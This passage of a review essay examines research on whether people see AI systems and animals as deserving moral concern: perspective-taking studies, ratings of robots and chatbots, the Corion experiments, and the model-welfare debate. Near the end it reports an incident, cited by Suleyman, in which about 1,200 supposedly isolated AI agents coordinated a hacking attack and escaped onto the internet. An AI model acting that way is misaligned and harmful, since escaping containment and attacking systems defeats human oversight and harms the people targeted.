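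Kind-hearted people may report more empathic concern and more moral concern without the first causing the second. If so, someone who rates their empathic concern at 4 after trying to stay detached is probably kinder by temperament than someone who reaches 4 only after trying hard to imagine the emulation's feelings. The analysis compares people like these, so it could find a benefit from objectivity even if objectivity had no effect.

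The early supplement also reports no indirect effects in a check with the order reversed, in which moral concern leads to empathic concern. This check couldn't have shown which order is right, because the instructions hadn't changed moral concern and so couldn't have affected empathic concern through it.

The objective group in the emulation study may not have been more objective than the perspective-taking group. They rated their own objectivity at 3.72 out of 5, against 3.39 for the perspective-taking group, but the difference was not significant (p = .086). The instruction mainly reduced their attention to feelings.

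A comparison with the group that received no instructions is simpler, because it doesn't depend on the mediators. In the emulation study, instructions to stay objective made almost no difference to moral concern or substratism. In the pig study, the objective group was less speciesist than the group with no instructions, by 0.41 points. Taken alone, this difference would be significant (p ≈ .03, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations), but it is one of several possible comparisons, and the test across all three groups was not significant (p = .097). The difference is a reason to run a larger study comparing instructions to stay objective with no instructions.

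A larger study would also help with perspective-taking, since neither experiment could rule out a modest benefit. Ladak and colleagues planned for samples of 250, enough to detect small to medium effects, and ended up with about 90 people per instruction. Compared with no instructions, the emulation results are consistent with perspective-taking changing moral concern by anywhere from about -0.6 to +0.4 points. For pigs, the range is about -0.1 to +0.9. Neither effect was statistically significant, but the pig results are too uncertain to conclude that perspective-taking has no effect.

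Participants also found the emulation story less believable than the pig story, rating it 2.51 out of 5 compared with 4.32. Ladak and colleagues suggest that perspective-taking may help most with moderately distant beings such as pigs and fail with very distant ones such as emulations. But because the emulation story was also less believable, the two studies can't separate the effect of distance from that of believability. A reader who doubts that software can suffer may be able to imagine its suffering, as one does with a character in a novel, without deciding that it deserves moral concern.

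An emulation is also an unusual artificial mind, because it copies a human brain. Even so, people given no instructions showed less moral concern for emulations than a similar group showed for farmed pigs (4.05 against 4.72). This fits Wilks's remarks about substrate, but doubt about whether emulations could exist or feel anything would produce the same gap.

### Later tests of perspective-taking and persuasion

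In July 2024 Carter Allen and Caviola, without Wilks, had the language model GPT-4o argue to American adults, over four rounds of conversation, that harming a digital human (a complete simulation of a person) would be as wrong as harming a biological one. Participants' average rating of how bad it would be to harm a digital human rose from 44 to 57 out of 100, and their rating of a digital human's capacity to suffer rose from 54 to 64. Allen and Caviola warn that people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

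Later experiments have found that chatbots can have lasting effects on people's views and can be more persuasive than humans. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used five-minute conversations about immoral events. The chatbot pushed low ratings of an event up and high ratings down, so the technique does not inherently make people more concerned. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked with either an AI system or a human persuader without being told which. Neither study was about the moral standing of digital minds, about which people may have weaker opinions to begin with.

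*Wild Narratives* (2024) had chatbots speak as animals, combining conversation with perspective-taking. Each of the 240 participants talked to one of eight versions. Chatbots that told the animal's story in the first person seemed more like animals, and people who talked to them had more positive attitudes and were more willing to help. This doesn't contradict the pig study, in which readers had to imagine the animal's perspective themselves, because here the animal speaks to people directly.

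More vivid material may also help, according to Ryan, Billet and Weary's *Facilitating perspective-taking with animals in human decision-making* (2026). They asked 51 Canadian students, in 12 focus groups, to consider how dairy cows and calves experience separation soon after birth. Half the groups heard a description, and half watched 22 minutes of a documentary filmed from close to the animals' point of view. The groups that watched the film discussed the animals' feelings in more detail. But some students became distressed, and others doubted they could know what a cow feels. Ryan and colleagues warn that distress can lead people to avoid thinking about an animal's suffering, which would be another reason why greater empathy might not produce greater moral concern.

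## Which AI systems people see as moral patients, 2023 to 2026

The perspective-taking experiments asked people about one hypothetical mind, the brain emulation. Real AI systems vary widely, and someone who feels nothing for a chatbot might still hesitate to kick a robot dog. Wilks, Ladak and Steve Loughnan, another Edinburgh psychologist, have studied which of these systems people see as moral agents and which as moral patients.

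### More blame than concern

*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks, 2024) reviews research on whether people see AI systems as moral patients. Some of the influences it covers, such as how much of a mind people think an entity has, also affect moral judgements of humans. Others are specific to AI, such as whether the person judging is a science-fiction fan. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff published a different article under the same title that year.

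People generally blame an AI more readily than they show moral concern for it. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, describe earlier studies of both. In one, participants judged a human, a corporation and a robot that each chose a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. They put some blame on the robot, but less than on the other two. In another, which asked about 11 possible rights for AIs, most people weakly supported protection from cruelty and supported none of the other ten.

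Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans, who placed robots and AI at the fringes of their moral circles, further out than apple trees and murderers. The strongest of about fifteen predictors of concern were low substratism, identifying as a science-fiction fan, positive emotions towards AIs such as admiration, and techno-animism (the belief that technological objects can have a soul or life force). Participants also thought future AIs would have more emotional capacity than current ones, so low concern today may not last.

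Substratism is an uninformative predictor of moral concern for artificial beings, because agreeing that they count for less is nearly the same as having less concern for them. Being a science-fiction fan is more informative, but the effect may be less specific to AI than the review suggests. Children who were regularly around dogs leaned towards saving dogs in the boat dilemmas, and both results involve familiarity with the beings in question. Being a fan may not cause the concern, since people who already like robots presumably seek out stories about them.

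### Robots, chatbots and cars beside ants and rivers

For their own study, Ladak and colleagues asked 975 American adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, a river, an ant, a cat, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw a random 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. Pairs of questions, answered from 0 to 100, measured four qualities:

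- agency: how far the entity can make plans and control itself;
- experience: how far it can feel pain and pleasure;
- moral agency: how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome;
- moral patiency: how wrong it would be to harm the entity, and how far it deserves moral concern.

The table gives the extremes. Jennie is a robotic puppy for companionship, Cicero is a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, and Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner.

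| Average rating | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Self-driving Tesla, 54.6 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.7 | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |

Every AI scored below an ant on moral patiency. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. But they rated ChatGPT's moral agency about the same as a cat's, and the Tesla's about the same as a chimpanzee's. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people look for something to blame when a machine can do serious harm, and they worry that blaming the car could deflect responsibility from the company that made it.

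These averages can hide a minority who give much higher ratings. In a national survey, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 10 per cent of Americans believed ChatGPT was sentient, and 20 per cent believed that at least some existing AI was. If nine people in ten rated a chatbot's experience at 0 and the tenth rated it at 60, the average would be 6, within the table's range. The essay *AI rights will divide us* predicts a period of confusion and disagreement about AI sentience, with everyone very unlikely to change their minds at once.

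The survey also compared concern for 11 kinds of AI. Respondents showed the most concern for digital copies of human brains and for humanlike robots, and the least for video-game characters. The emulation in the 2023 experiments was therefore probably one of the easier artificial minds to care about.

It is less clear what the patiency score measures. Participants rated a river very low on agency and experience but high on moral patiency, well above any AI, though they presumably did not think it could suffer. The score may partly reflect harm to others, since polluting a river harms the fish in it and the people who drink from it, and damaging a robot harms its owner.

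The four AIs with the highest patiency scores were Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged industrial robot Spot and the Tesla. Ladak and colleagues point out that all four have bodies, but so does the Roomba, which came last. Spot and the Tesla are expensive machines, and participants did not think them more capable of feeling than most of the other AIs. Their high scores seem to reflect concern for property, although Ladak and colleagues think this unlikely based on a supplementary analysis. A better test would be to ask participants about harm to the AI for its own sake, with the owner's loss ruled out.

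Among the AIs, a ten-point increase in perceived experience was associated with an increase of about four points in moral patiency, and a ten-point increase in perceived agency with an increase of two. But together the two ratings explained only 18 per cent of the variation in patiency. In an exploratory analysis of all 26 entities, both associations were somewhat stronger for AIs than for the other entities.

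Participants who were more familiar with AI attributed slightly more moral patiency to it. This fits Wilks's expectation that contact would increase moral concern, though people who like AI may use it more. The study involved no contact with the systems, and several were unfamiliar to most participants. Someone who has read two sentences about the companion chatbot Replika may judge it differently from someone who has talked to it every night for a year.

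### One assistant, described as autonomous or sentient

Ratings like these can't show whether believing that an AI can feel makes people care about it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* by varying what people read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. Their four experiments had 2,702 participants. Wilks was not involved.

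In the first experiment, about half of 254 participants read that Corion could switch itself on and choose its own goals. For example, it dropped its calculations to read about wind when a cool breeze came through the room. The others read that Corion stayed off until someone turned it on. In the second experiment, about half of 256 participants read that Corion had sensations and moods and took intense pleasure in the breeze, and the others read that it felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss made it work overtime after it was blamed for a mistake. The last two experiments combined the descriptions, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

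Across the four experiments, describing Corion as sentient raised moral consideration for AIs more than describing it as autonomous did. Describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. In each of the first two experiments separately, however, autonomy raised moral consideration more than sentience did, as these increases on seven-point scales show (calculated from the reported confidence intervals).

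| Measure | Autonomous, not non-autonomous | Sentient, not non-sentient |
|---|---|---|
| How well people should treat AIs | 0.6 points (d = 0.44) | 0.3 points (d = 0.24, p = .054) |
| Whether fairness applies to AIs | 0.5 points (d = 0.33) | 0.4 points (d = 0.26) |

The differences between the two columns are small enough to be due to chance. The overall ranking must therefore depend mainly on the last two experiments, which had about four-fifths of the participants and compared both descriptions within the same design.

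All these effects are small compared with the change in beliefs about Corion, whose sentience ratings rose by 63 points out of 100 when it was described as sentient. One likely reason is that the moral questions were about "robots/AIs" in general. A participant could think it cruel to overwork Corion and still see nothing wrong with overworking a present-day chatbot. The experiments therefore probably understate how much people would care about a particular AI they believed could feel.

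Participants who read that Corion was autonomous also rated its sentience about 30 points higher than those who read that it was not, although a machine can be autonomous without feeling anything. Autonomy may have raised moral concern partly by making Corion seem sentient.

In the second experiment, the sentient description raised moral concern for AI, but it also made people see AI as more harmful (d = 0.32) and made them more inclined to ban advanced kinds of it (d = 0.30). If the public came to believe that AI was sentient, people might want to treat it better and also to have less of it. Research on dogs and pigs is of little help in understanding this combination, because few people feel threatened by pigs.

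### Whether concern for AI is warranted

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later took charge of Microsoft's AI division, thinks people who care about AIs are making a mistake. In his essay *A warning about 'model welfare'* (16 September 2026), he argues that AIs are "internally hollow" and that developers must not train them to act as though they have feelings. He mainly criticizes Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a published constitution. Anthropic writes there that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient but considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution".

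Suleyman first objects that this is circular. Anthropic teaches Claude that its moral status is uncertain, so Claude's expressions of uncertainty result from training and aren't evidence of an inner life. This seems right, but it applies equally to a model trained to deny having feelings. The objection removes one possible source of evidence but doesn't show that AIs feel nothing.

Suleyman also objects that Anthropic encourages Claude to take on human qualities, so that it will seem to have a self whether or not it has one. The ratings of Jennie give this worry some support, since people rated this lifelike robot puppy higher on experience than any other AI.

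The remaining objection is the most relevant to whether AIs are conscious. Suleyman argues that consciousness probably evolved to help living things stay alive, and that language models have no comparable drive to survive. The essay cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. But Suleyman concedes that the science is unsettled, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's flat statement that AIs "are not conscious".

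Suleyman adds that an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. He cites an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated a hacking attack and broke out onto the internet. This risk is a reason for developers to be careful about what they teach AIs to believe about themselves, but it isn't evidence about whether AIs can suffer.

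In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, though they do not rule out conscious machines. They argue that even a conscious AI would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood. This leaves room for moral concern, since a dog is a moral patient without being a person.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Caviola, Wilks's co-author on the boat dilemmas, are on the other side of the dispute. Suleyman cites their Guardian essay of 19 July 2026, "Could AI Be Conscious?", as an example of the view that AIs may deserve protections like those of other conscious beings.

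The case for taking possible AI consciousness seriously rests on two premises. The first is that if an AI can feel, its feelings matter. Ladak (2023), in *What Would Qualify an Artificial Intelligence for Moral Standing?*, defends this premise and sees a strong case for also granting moral standing to some AIs that have preferences and goals but no sentience. The second premise is that nobody can yet rule such feelings out. In *AI and Consciousness*, a book draft of January 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes that AI systems might be as richly conscious as humans within five to thirty years, or might be capable only of "empty mimicry", and that experts do not know which. If both premises hold, precautions with little downside make sense even at a low probability of consciousness. Suleyman would reply that the probability is very low and that the precautions would make AI harder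 to control.

In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that the biological sceptics and their opponents both overestimate the evidence, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. An agnostic still has to decide how cautious to be given the uncertainty.

Surveys of public attitudes can't settle the dispute. Neither ChatGPT's low average rating nor the one American in ten who thought it sentient shows whether it feels anything. McClelland wants any answer to rest on scientific evidence rather than intuition, and intuitions about AI seem to respond to features, such as a puppy's face, that may have nothing to do with consciousness. People could care about a robot puppy that feels nothing while ignoring a faceless program that suffers.

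*Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* calls for research on both when AIs seem conscious to people and whether they are. The 2025 study by Ladak and colleagues, including Wilks, belongs to the first kind. They favour designing AIs for high-stakes uses so that people attribute to them only as much moral agency and patiency as they really have. In recommending this, they take no position on whether any current AI is a moral patient, but developers can follow the recommendation fully only if they know the answer.
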